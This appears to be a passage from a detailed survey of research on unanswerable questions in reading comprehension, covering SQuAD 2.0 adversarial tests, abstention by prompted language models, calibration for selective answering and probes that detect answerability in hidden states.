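The category results are averages over questions that people happened to write. A model can do well on these questions and still fail on similar ones outside the dataset.

Word overlap is one likely source of such failures. Sen and Saffari measured the share of each question's words that also appeared in the paragraph. When overlap was higher, more of their five models got answerable questions right, and fewer recognised unanswerable ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models treated shared words as a sign that an answer existed. Unanswerable questions that closely match the paragraph may be harder for any reader, and Sen and Saffari had no human results for comparison.

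Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for misleading questions automatically:

1. Take a development question that the model answers, and record the answer and its probability.
2. Replace a name in the question with another of the same type, such as one person or place with another.
3. Check whether the model gives the same answer with an even higher probability. If so, the search has succeeded.
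4. Otherwise, keep the most promising versions and make further replacements, up to six in total.

BERT-Large, trained on SQuAD 2.0, correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with 99% probability when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question.

The search succeeded for 54.7% of the questions BERT answered and 34.5% of those RoBERTa answered. Of 100 successful cases Welbl and colleagues read, 84 were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or none. The rest were ungrammatical, incoherent or still had the original answer, so the true rate for BERT is closer to 46%.

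These rates describe the worst case, as with Jia and Liang's AddSent. The search could try up to 7,680 versions of each question and needed only one success, so the rates do not mean that BERT would fail on half of all altered questions. For nearly half of the questions, BERT ignored at least one change of name that made its answer wrong.

Training on unanswerable questions had helped somewhat. With a much smaller search, the success rate was 34% for the SQuAD 2.0 model and 70% for one trained on SQuAD 1.1. The comparison favours the SQuAD 2.0 model, since the SQuAD 1.1 model could not abstain.

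Welbl and colleagues then trained BERT with additional altered questions, all labelled unanswerable. One version used random replacements, and the other used replacements found by the search.

| Training | Search succeeded | HasAns F1 | NoAns | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random replacements | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With replacements from the search | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

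Random replacements worked better against the search, but part of the improvement may come from the model abstaining more often, since HasAns fell by 4.9 points. Abstention is a harder explanation to apply to the last row, where the search succeeded about half as often as before while HasAns and NoAns each changed by about 1 point. Two models with almost the same official scores can therefore differ greatly in how often they overlook a changed name.

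The extra questions also helped models choose between possible answers. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-Base on answerable questions whose paragraphs contained only one span of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. They then tested it on paragraphs with several such spans. Adding altered, unanswerable questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9 on numbers, from 58.2 to 65.6 on dates and from 63.1 to 66.6 on people. Ordinary training without this restriction gave F1 scores between 78 and 82, so the added questions recovered only part of the loss.

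### Protection against an added sentence

Tran and colleagues also checked whether training on SQuAD 2.0 protected models against misleading sentences like Jia and Liang's. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on each version of SQuAD, then tested them on answerable questions after adding a sentence similar to AddOneSent's to the end of each paragraph.

| F1 with the added sentence | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 and forced to answer |
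|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

The two groups of models made different mistakes. The added sentence changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 25% to 29% of questions for the SQuAD 1.1 models and 8% to 11% for the SQuAD 2.0 models. The SQuAD 2.0 models switched from a correct answer to an abstention on another 15% to 21%. SQuAD's scoring treats wrong answers and these abstentions alike, which can make the SQuAD 2.0 models seem worse.

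When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the SQuAD 2.0 models scored 5 to 7 points higher than their SQuAD 1.1 counterparts. Training on unanswerable questions had made them better at rejecting the false answer, but they often failed to return to the true one. Getting this gain requires knowing in advance that every question has an answer.

On ordinary paragraphs, with no added sentence, BERT scored 78.4 when it could abstain and 88.5 when it was forced to answer. The SQuAD 1.1 version scored almost the same, 88.4, so the model's ability to choose spans had not suffered. The whole 10-point gap came from withholding answers.

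The benefit extended to answerable questions from five other datasets. With the added sentence, forced answers from the SQuAD 2.0 models averaged 42.3 F1, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models. Without it, the SQuAD 2.0 models averaged 53.7 and the SQuAD 1.1 models 54.5.

The added sentence reversed each model's decision on roughly a fifth of the unanswerable questions, although it was not meant to make any of them answerable. Each model switched from abstaining to answering on 10% to 11% of these questions, and from answering to abstaining on another 7% to 10%. These opposite changes largely cancelled out in the NoAns score, which fell by only 1.1 to 3.8 points.

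### Questions from other sources

A model that had learned to recognise missing information in general should also do so in other kinds of text, but models transferred poorly when applied directly to other datasets. Sen and Saffari's SQuAD 2.0 model scored between 41.1 and 48.7 F1 on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and NewsQA, well below the models trained on those datasets. The best model trained on another dataset scored 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0, only 3.4 points more than never answering. In Yatskar's earlier tests with a version of BiDAF, the model trained on QuAC scored 25.4 on SQuAD 2.0, and the one trained on CoQA scored 38.1.

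These overall scores combine failures to find answers with failures to abstain. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don’t Know?*, measured the two separately on very simple questions. They took sentences and events from ACE, a collection of annotated texts, and asked where or when each event happened. Their test set, ACE-whQA, has three parts:

| Part | Questions | Example sentence | Example question | Correct response |
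|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 238 | She lost her seat in the 1997 election. | When was the loss? | 1997 |
| Unanswerable, with a competing span | 250 | She travelled to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election. | Where was the loss? | Abstain |
| Unanswerable, without a competing span | 246 | He was arrested for his crimes. | When was the arrest? | Abstain |

The second part resembles SQuAD 2.0, since each sentence contains a span of the right type. The third should be easier because its sentences contain no such span. Sulem and colleagues checked every question by hand and edited some sentences to add or remove a place or time.

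BERT-Large, trained on SQuAD 2.0, scored 78.4 on the unanswerable questions in that dataset's development set. On ACE-whQA, it abstained on 20.8% of the unanswerable questions with a competing span and 28.5% of those without one. It therefore answered more than 70% of the questions about a time or place when the sentence mentioned none.

The model's F1 on the answerable part was 62.4 in the paper and 68.8 in Sulem and colleagues' poster. Either figure added to either unanswerable score comes to less than 100, the total for a system that never answers. At this threshold, the scores give no evidence that the model could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in these sentences.

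The design of SQuAD 2.0 may partly explain the failure on the easier questions. Because Rajpurkar and colleagues required a plausible answer for every unanswerable question, the training data contained few cases where the paragraph had no span of the right type. The threshold may also have contributed, since Sulem and colleagues tuned it on SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs but applied it to single sentences. The test covers only times and places, so the model might do better on other questions.

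Additional training on a different task helped considerably. MNLI contains about 393,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The last label, "neutral", is close in meaning to "unanswerable" in question answering. Sulem and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI before SQuAD 2.0. As a control, they repeated this with the same pairs but only two labels, "contradiction" and "non-contradiction", which combined the neutral and implied pairs.

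| | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI with three labels first | MNLI with two labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, overall F1 | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, NoAns | 78.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| ACE-whQA, answerable F1 | 62.4 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| ACE-whQA, abstained with a competing span | 20.8 | 46.4 | 26.0 |
| ACE-whQA, abstained without a competing span | 28.5 | 75.6 | 47.2 |

The control used the same amount of data, so the larger gains in the last two rows probably came from learning to separate what a sentence implies from what it leaves open. The three-label model still answered more than half of the questions with a competing span. The two-label model had the highest NoAns score on SQuAD 2.0, but it abstained much less often than the three-label model on the new unanswerable questions. A developer choosing between them by SQuAD 2.0 scores would have picked the one that was worse at detecting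 missing information elsewhere.

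## Language models that answer from a prompt (2020–2026)

From 2020, researchers also tested general language models on SQuAD 2.0. These models continue a text one word or part of a word at a time. The model receives the paragraph, the question and any instructions as a single text, called the prompt, and writes a response that can include words not in the paragraph. It has no null span, so it abstains only if it writes something like "unanswerable". It also does not produce a no-answer score to compare with a threshold, so anyone who wants it to abstain more often has to reword the prompt or train the model further.

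*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports an F1 of 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0 with a few solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot"). This was slightly better than the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained on the dataset in 2018, but BERT had already reached 83.1. With no examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), GPT-3 scored about 60, only some 10 points above the score for never answering.

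### Scoring a written reply

The official scoring program accepts only an empty string as an abstention, so researchers first have to decide which replies to convert into one. The simplest method is to accept a single fixed word. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, used a list of 12 phrases, including "N/A", "I don't know" and "Answer not in context". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, had a second language model judge each reply. For the question about the name of the 1937 treaty, the three methods would probably give these results:

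| Reply | Fixed word | List of phrases | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unanswerable" | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention |
| "I don't know" | Answer | Abstention | Abstention |
| "The passage does not name the treaty" | Answer | Answer | Abstention |
| "It isn't named, but it may be the Bald Eagle Protection Act" | Answer | Answer | Unclear |

The third reply is correct and more helpful than the first, but two of the methods mark it wrong. The fourth is hard even for a person to classify. Under AbstentionBench's instructions, a reply with enough caveats counts as an abstention, but this one also gives the plausible answer that the question's writer had highlighted.

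Answerable questions have a similar problem. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, discuss a question whose reference answers include a "round trip through all sites in Milan" with a maximum length of 10 km. A model might write "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan", which means the same thing but has an EM of 0 and an F1 of only 0.57. Systems that copied spans from the paragraph could lose points for choosing the wrong boundaries, but not for rephrasing.

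Some researchers avoid the problem by fixing the form of the reply. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" in a set format, so a program can detect it by exact comparison. But strict formats can cause their own errors. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), a Llama model trained with one method began its reasoning with the wrong characters, and its SQuAD 2.0 results collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse at least partly to this formatting error.

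### Permission to abstain

Slobodkin and colleagues tested whether models would abstain more often if the prompt mentioned that option. They used three instruction-tuned models, which had been further trained on written instructions and suitable responses. One prompt only asked the model to answer the question from the passage. The other added, "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'."

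They report overall and HasAns scores for the whole development set. The NoAns scores below are calculated from those two and are uncertain by about 0.2 points.

| Without → with permission | HasAns F1 | NoAns | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 94.3 → 92.3 | 23 → 87 | 58.6 → 89.6 |
| Flan-UL2 | 94.7 → 93.2 | 30 → 88 | 62.3 → 90.5 |
| OPT-IML | 93.2 → 84.9 | 28 → 82 | 60.6 → 83.5 |

Like a lower no-answer threshold, the extra sentence raised NoAns and reduced HasAns. The two Flan models gained about 60 points on NoAns and lost at most 2 on HasAns, whereas OPT-IML lost 8 on HasAns. The Flan models could evidently distinguish most of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, but the first prompt did little to make them abstain.

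A prompt is a much cruder control than a threshold. Each new prompt requires running the model on the questions again, and nobody can predict how far a change of wording will shift the balance between answering and abstaining. The replies also do not rank the questions by confidence, so they cannot be used to plot a precision–recall curve.

### Wording and examples

Slobodkin and colleagues chose their wording by comparing three versions on 400 questions from the training set, half of them unanswerable.

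| Overall F1 | Flan-T5-XXL | Flan-UL2 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the passage cannot answer the question, reply "unanswerable" | 89.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| If there is no correct answer, reply "N/A" | 84.2 | 86.8 | 71.6 |
| If you don't know the answer, reply "IDK" | 67.2 | 80.5 | 65.2 |

The choice of wording changed scores by between 10 and 22 points. The versions differed in both the condition for abstaining and the word to write, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The conditions also have different meanings. For example, "Who discovered Y. pestis?" has a correct answer, which a model may have learned in pretraining, so only the first version clearly tells the model to abstain when the paragraph leaves the name out.

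Examples in the prompt also affected abstention. In another test, Slobodkin and colleagues included two solved examples in every prompt. They either told the model in the instructions that a question might have no answer, made one of the examples unanswerable, did both, or did neither. The scores below are F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, like Heinrich and colleagues' NoAnsF1.

| Possibility of no answer | Flan-T5-XXL | Flan-UL2 | OPT-IML |
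|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 52.6 | 67.7 | 10.0 |
| In an example | 88.7 | 92.0 | 58.1 |
| In the instructions | 91.1 | 92.3 | 75.0 |
| In both | 91.2 | 92.5 | 79.3 |

OPT-IML scored 43.9 on this measure without any examples. Two answerable examples lowered its NoAns score from 28 to about 5, presumably because they suggested that every question had an answer. Such examples raised the Flan models' NoAns scores, for less clear reasons. Flan-T5's 52.6 is an average over three sets of examples with a standard deviation of 11.7, so a single set could have given a very different result.

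Examples in a prompt can help a model in ways beyond showing it the answer format. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024) report in *Question* that Llama 3's developers got higher scores by including earlier questions and answers about the same document. Fischer and colleagues left these out because the trained systems in their comparison received one question at a time. The crowdworkers whose answers produced the human score had a similar advantage, since they saw all of a paragraph's questions together.

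### Long replies and lost points

Fischer and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and five Llama models on the full development set. They prompted each model to decide whether the question was answerable, to write only "unanswerable" if it was not, and otherwise to quote the answer as briefly as possible. The prompt included one solved example, an answerable question. For comparison, they ran a small RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0, using a tuned no-answer threshold.

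| | HasAns EM | HasAns F1 | NoAns | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 83.5 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.6 | 65.8 | 81.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43.8 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1 | 74.2 | 31.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9 | 59.4 | 40.8 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 80.8 | 13.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.7 | 55.3 | 1.3 | 28.3 |

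Llama 3.1 8B found answers almost as well as RoBERTa but rarely abstained in the required form, and its overall F1 was below the 50.1 that a system would score by never answering. Its HasAns and NoAns scores add up to less than 100, but wordy replies lower both scores, so the low total does not show that the model was unable to recognise unanswerable questions. Fischer and colleagues note that the Llama models sometimes explained why a question was unanswerable instead of writing the single required word. A program removed some common extra phrases before scoring, but others remained.

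GPT-4 Turbo's results also show signs of long replies. Its HasAns F1 was 26 points above its EM, compared with 5 points for RoBERTa. Fischer and colleagues also counted the character changes needed to make each reply correct. On unanswerable questions, GPT-4 Turbo's replies needed 32 on average. About half were already correct, so the wrong ones needed about 64 each, compared with 17 for RoBERTa. Many of the wrong replies must have been whole sentences, and some may have been abstentions worded differently from the expected answer. The prompt may have encouraged long replies, since it told the model to think step by step as well as to be brief.

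Different studies may calculate their scores with different formulas. Sekharan and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT scored 18.1 EM and 56 F1 on SQuAD 2.0. Under the official rules, EM and F1 can differ only on answerable questions, so a gap of 38 points overall would require a gap of about 76 points on those questions. ChatGPT's gap on SQuAD 1.1 was 23 points, so the F1 of 56 is probably not the official average.

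### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstention more broadly by running 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that nobody can answer yet, questions with false premises and questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. The 3,500 questions sampled from SQuAD 2.0 belong to this last group.

The prompt for SQuAD 2.0 includes an instruction to respond "using only information given in the context" but does not mention abstaining. One paragraph lists yearly events at the University of Chicago, including some in January and May, and the question is what the university holds every February. Qwen 2.5 32B replied that the context mentioned no event in February. The judge can credit this reply, but the official SQuAD program would give it 0.

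The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies and detected 83% of the abstentions. Its prompt also indicated whether abstaining was the correct response, which could have made it more likely to count vague replies to unanswerable questions as abstentions.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, which corresponds to the NoAns score for SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 69% on the group of questions with missing context, but a NoAns score of 13.7 in Fischer and colleagues' test. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the group includes other datasets as well as SQuAD 2.0 and the prompts differed. But part of the difference is probably due to the use of a judge that accepts abstentions in any wording.

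Larger models did little better on average across the benchmark. Llama 3.1's recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. On SQuAD 2.0, however, Fischer and colleagues found that the 70-billion version did much better, although some of that advantage may have come from following the required format more closely.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models with versions of them that had been further trained to write out intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer. The table gives averages over the benchmark's datasets.

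| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| With reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| With reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 points while accuracy rose, though the drop on SQuAD 2.0 alone may have differed. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training models to produce correct final answers pushes them to answer even when a question has no answer. The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that were missing from the final answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same pattern in mathematics, where models could often explain what a problem lacked if interrupted partway but still went on to try to solve it.

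Training stages other than reasoning training also mattered. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. On questions with missing context, recall dropped sharply at the first stage, when the model learned from sample instructions and responses, possibly because few of those samples lacked necessary information.

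Instructions helped, as they did in Slobodkin and colleagues' tests. A general set of instructions that told models not to guess when the evidence was insufficient raised recall, with little increase in needless abstentions. They also described several of the benchmark's other kinds of question, so the improvement may be smaller on questions they do not cover.

### Results in 2026

Sekharan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models on 10,000 development questions. Anthropic and Google both have newer models. Each model had to answer in a fixed field and enter an empty list to abstain, which made abstentions easy to identify. An automatic search had chosen the prompt by comparing results with SQuAD's reference answers, so the prompt, like a threshold, was tuned to the dataset.

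The scores below come from the published counts. The last column is the share of all questions on which the model correctly decided whether to answer. It is missing for the models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 because the counts do not separate their abstentions from their wrong answers.

| | HasAns EM | NoAns | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | 88.7 | 92.7% |
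| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7 | 71.1 | 84.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3 | 60.2 | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 48.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 94.6 | |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 80.9 | 94.0 | |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 88.1 | |

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly decided whether to answer 94.1% of the time, the same rate as Retro-Reader, which was trained on SQuAD 2.0. Claude abstained on only 3.3% of the answerable questions, compared with about 22% for Hu and colleagues' best system in 2018. Claude's exact-match score on answerable questions (HasAns EM) is fairly low, mainly because 888 of its answers did not exactly match a reference answer.

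Many of those answers may have been acceptable. Sekharan and colleagues gave them to another model, GPT-6 Luna, in two tests. Shown only the reference answers for comparison, it accepted 35.5% of them as equivalent. Shown the paragraph and question but no references, it accepted 95.3% as complete and supported by the text. Gemini's lead over Claude in EM is therefore weak evidence that it understood the paragraphs better, and Claude scored higher when answers earned credit for having a similar meaning to the reference.

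In the second test, GPT-6 Luna also accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to unanswerable questions. The accepted answers covered 7.7% of the unanswerable questions for Claude and 10.3% for Gemini, close to the 7% to 10.9% that human readers had judged to be mislabelled. This similarity suggests that the questions may be mislabelled, but no person checked the answers, and the plausible answers that the question writers highlighted might mislead a judge too.

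Smaller models still abstain much less reliably, even with some training. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, the best versions of a Qwen3 model and a Llama model, both trained on a selected part of SQuAD 2.0, abstained on 71.6% and 73.0% of the unanswerable development questions, respectively.

### Test questions in the training data

The development questions and their labels have been public since 2018, so a model trained on large amounts of web text may have seen them. Stanford's hidden test set offered better protection, but using it required submitting a program, which is impractical for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Studies of prompted models generally use the development set instead.

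A model can be exposed to a benchmark in several ways. Slobodkin and colleagues describe models like theirs as trained mainly on question-answering datasets such as SQuAD. Even if that training left out the development questions, it would have taught the models how long SQuAD answers are and which spans annotators prefer. The models' scores of around 90 therefore do not show how well a model would do without experience of the task. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that results on their benchmark may become inflated over time because it uses only public data.

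The highest scores in Sekharan and colleagues' study should be read with particular caution. They kept the development questions out of their fine-tuning data, but the models could still have been exposed to them in earlier training. Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B had a NoAns score of 94.6, although wrong labels should limit even a perfect reader to between 89 and 93. Its HasAns EM of 93.9 is also higher than XLNet's 89.9 on SQuAD 1.1, where models could not abstain. The model may have seen the questions before, or it may have learned the dataset's patterns unusually well from 87,000 training questions. Its overall EM of 94.2 is above the leaderboard record of 90.9, but that record comes from the hidden test set.

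Exposure to SQuAD data does not guarantee a high score, as the low NoAns scores of several Llama models show. A model that had seen mostly SQuAD 1.1 might even abstain less often, since every question in that dataset has an answer.

### Answers from outside the paragraph

Earlier systems could only copy a span from the paragraph, so any answer they gave to an unanswerable question was a span that the text did not support as an answer. A language model can also draw on what it learned in pretraining, as Fischer and colleagues point out. If it answers "Who discovered Y. pestis?" with "Alexandre Yersin", the answer is true, but SQuAD 2.0 counts it as an error because the paragraph does not name him.

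A model that names Yersin from outside knowledge makes a different error from one that returns the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the name of the 1937 treaty. It may have detected that the paragraph lacked the answer but failed to follow the instruction to use only the paragraph, or it may never have checked. The NoAns score does not distinguish between these cases. Outside knowledge can also raise the HasAns score if a model answers correctly without using the text.

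The problem affects only some unanswerable questions. A question about another report's sea-level projection may well have an answer outside the paragraph, but a question about what BSkyB gave away unconditionally has no true answer if the company gave nothing away unconditionally. Asking each question without its paragraph would help to identify the ones a model can answer from memory. Kirichenko and colleagues left an adapted version of Natural Questions out of AbstentionBench because many of its questions were answerable without the context, but they kept SQuAD 2.0, relying on the instruction to use only the context.

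Outside knowledge may explain few of the recent models' errors. GPT-6 Luna, which rated the answers, was told to reject claims that the paragraph did not support, even if they were true. It gave its lowest rating to only 20 of Claude's 426 answers to unanswerable questions and 12 of Gemini's 564. That rating covered answers that were unsupported, contradicted by the text or off the question. But GPT-6 Luna may have learned many of the same facts as Claude and Gemini, and could have mistaken a familiar answer for one that the paragraph stated.

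## Thresholds after SQuAD 2.0: doubt, internal signals and stated penalties (2020–2026)

SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only when the paragraph lacks an answer. Users of a question-answering system also want it to abstain when an answer exists but the system is likely to get it wrong. After 2020, researchers looked for scores that detect either problem, including scores taken from inside language models. Some also proposed telling the model the threshold in advance.

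### Two reasons to abstain

A system should abstain on the name of the 1937 treaty because the paragraph does not give it. The question about Fresno's record low temperature does have an answer, but a weak system may confuse it with the date of the record high in the same sentence. Suppose a system assigns these invented probabilities:

| Question | Best span | Other spans | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
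| Name of the 1937 treaty | "Bald Eagle Protection Act": 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Date of Fresno's record low | Date of the record low: 0.48 | Date of the record high: 0.47 | 0.05 |

No threshold on the probability of the best span gives the right result on both questions. Any threshold high enough to withhold the false treaty name (above 0.50) also withholds the correct date.

A threshold of 0.3 on the no-answer probability gives the right result on both, since the system abstains on the treaty and returns the date. But the date is more likely to be wrong than right, and the low no-answer probability of 0.05 does not reflect this. A user who wanted only reliable answers would prefer the system to withhold the date.

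### Selective question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied systems that should abstain when they are likely to be wrong. They trained BERT-Base on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on questions drawn half from SQuAD and half from another dataset, such as trivia or news. All the datasets were meant to contain only answerable questions. BERT gave exactly the right answer to 81% of the SQuAD questions, but to only 18–48% of those from the five other datasets.

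The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the best span, but the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. With one threshold for the whole mixture, BERT therefore returned too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether the first one's answer is right:

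1. They ran the trained BERT model on 1,600 new SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one other dataset, and marked each answer right or wrong.
2. They trained a random forest, a group of decision trees whose predictions are combined, to predict these marks. It used seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest probabilities in BERT's output.
3. They tested the result on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from a third dataset, which neither BERT nor the calibrator had seen.

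The measure was coverage at a fixed accuracy, the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping a given share of those answers correct. For example, a system that can answer at most 500 of 1,000 questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct has a coverage of 50% at 80% accuracy. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two extra datasets.

| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
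|---|---|---|
| Best span's probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with BERT also trained on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from BERT's overall accuracy of about 60% on the mixture. A perfect confidence score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. The system could then return all the right answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, which gives a coverage of 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

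The extra questions helped more when Kamath and colleagues used them to train the calibrator than when they added them to BERT's training data. The calibrator may have worked partly by detecting unfamiliar material, since passage length differs greatly between datasets and removing it from the calibrator's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy by about 4 points.

They also tested whether these confidence scores could detect unanswerable questions. On 4,000 development questions from SQuAD 2.0, using the best-performing threshold, the calibrator reached 54.0 EM and the best span's probability reached 53.1. Never answering would have scored 48.9. This near failure is unsurprising because BERT had trained only on answerable questions.

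In a more informative reverse test, Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and evaluated it again on the mixed test. With the calibrator, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 18.4%, compared with 18.5% after training on SQuAD 1.1. Learning to recognise unanswerable questions had barely helped the system predict its own mistakes, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are very different.

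The two reasons for abstaining can still apply to the same question. In one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues read 100 trivia questions on which the calibrator had withheld a correct answer. For 25 of these, the paragraph did not contain enough evidence for the answer, so abstaining was reasonable even though the dataset counted the question as answerable.

### Looking for answerability inside a language model

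At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something from these numbers. Slobodkin and colleagues had found that language models abstained far more often when the prompt allowed it. They used probes to test whether a model's hidden states distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones even when its replies did not.

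They took the last layer's hidden state for the first piece of each reply. For every combination of model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. With hidden state *h*, the probe computes

p(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where training sets the list of weights *w* and the number *b*. Besides SQuAD 2.0, they used a version of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions when the prompt did not mention abstaining. In each cell, the model's own reply comes first and the probe second.

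| Reply / probe | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 37.3 / 89.9 | 5.7 / 86.1 | 8.2 / 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 / 90.4 | 13.8 / 87.3 | 6.8 / 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | 43.9 / 82.8 | 21.8 / 85.5 | 17.1 / 75.5 |

Similar probes on the first layer, where a word's representation does not yet depend on the surrounding text, scored only 15 to 48. On SQuAD 2.0, the models' own replies scored 85 to 92 when the prompt permitted abstention, and the last-layer probes did almost as well. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed to abstain before the model wrote its answer.

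A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Slobodkin and colleagues also tried removing that information. They altered Flan-UL2's hidden states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 for detecting unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Based on the published EM scores, its NoAns score must have fallen from about 33 to 18. EM on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0, so the change did some general damage, but it harmed abstention much more.

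Slobodkin and colleagues found similar evidence in Flan-UL2's unselected replies. When they kept three candidate replies and accepted an abstention in any of them, F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4.

### Whether a probe and its threshold transfer

A probe that worked only on SQuAD 2.0 might have learned the habits of the people who wrote its questions. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes scored lower on datasets they had not trained on, but still well above the first-layer probes. Later results were less consistent. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained probes on 2,000 SQuAD questions using hidden states from the language model Gemma 2. The probes were right about 90% of the time on other SQuAD questions. They also did well on simple equations, which were unanswerable if a variable had no given value, but badly on questions about the age of a person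 named in a short text. None of those texts gave the person's age, and the label depended on whether the person was a celebrity whose age the model might know, so the poor result does not necessarily mean the probes failed to detect missing information in a passage.

Heindrich and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a large set of features with only a few active at once. The best single feature was about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Different features worked well on the other datasets, but choosing features by their SQuAD results often missed them.

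*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* describes a simpler score. The method subtracts the average hidden state of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones to get a direction **v**, scales **v** to length 1, and scores a new question by the dot product of its hidden state with **v**. The researchers tested candidate directions from different layers and positions by adding each to the model's hidden states, and kept the one that most increased the probability of replying "unanswerable".

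On the dataset that supplied the training examples, this method detected 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than a trained classifier's 86% to 87%. On other datasets, the classifier's detection rate fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for this method. The method's direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions in every dataset, but the best threshold varied by dataset. Resetting the threshold with labelled questions from the new dataset improved the results without changing the direction.

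A shift in the scores can make an old threshold useless. Suppose answerable questions in SQuAD score about 1 and unanswerable ones about 3, so a threshold of 2 separates them. If the scores in another dataset are about 4 and 6, they still rank the questions perfectly, but a threshold of 2 makes the system abstain on all of them.

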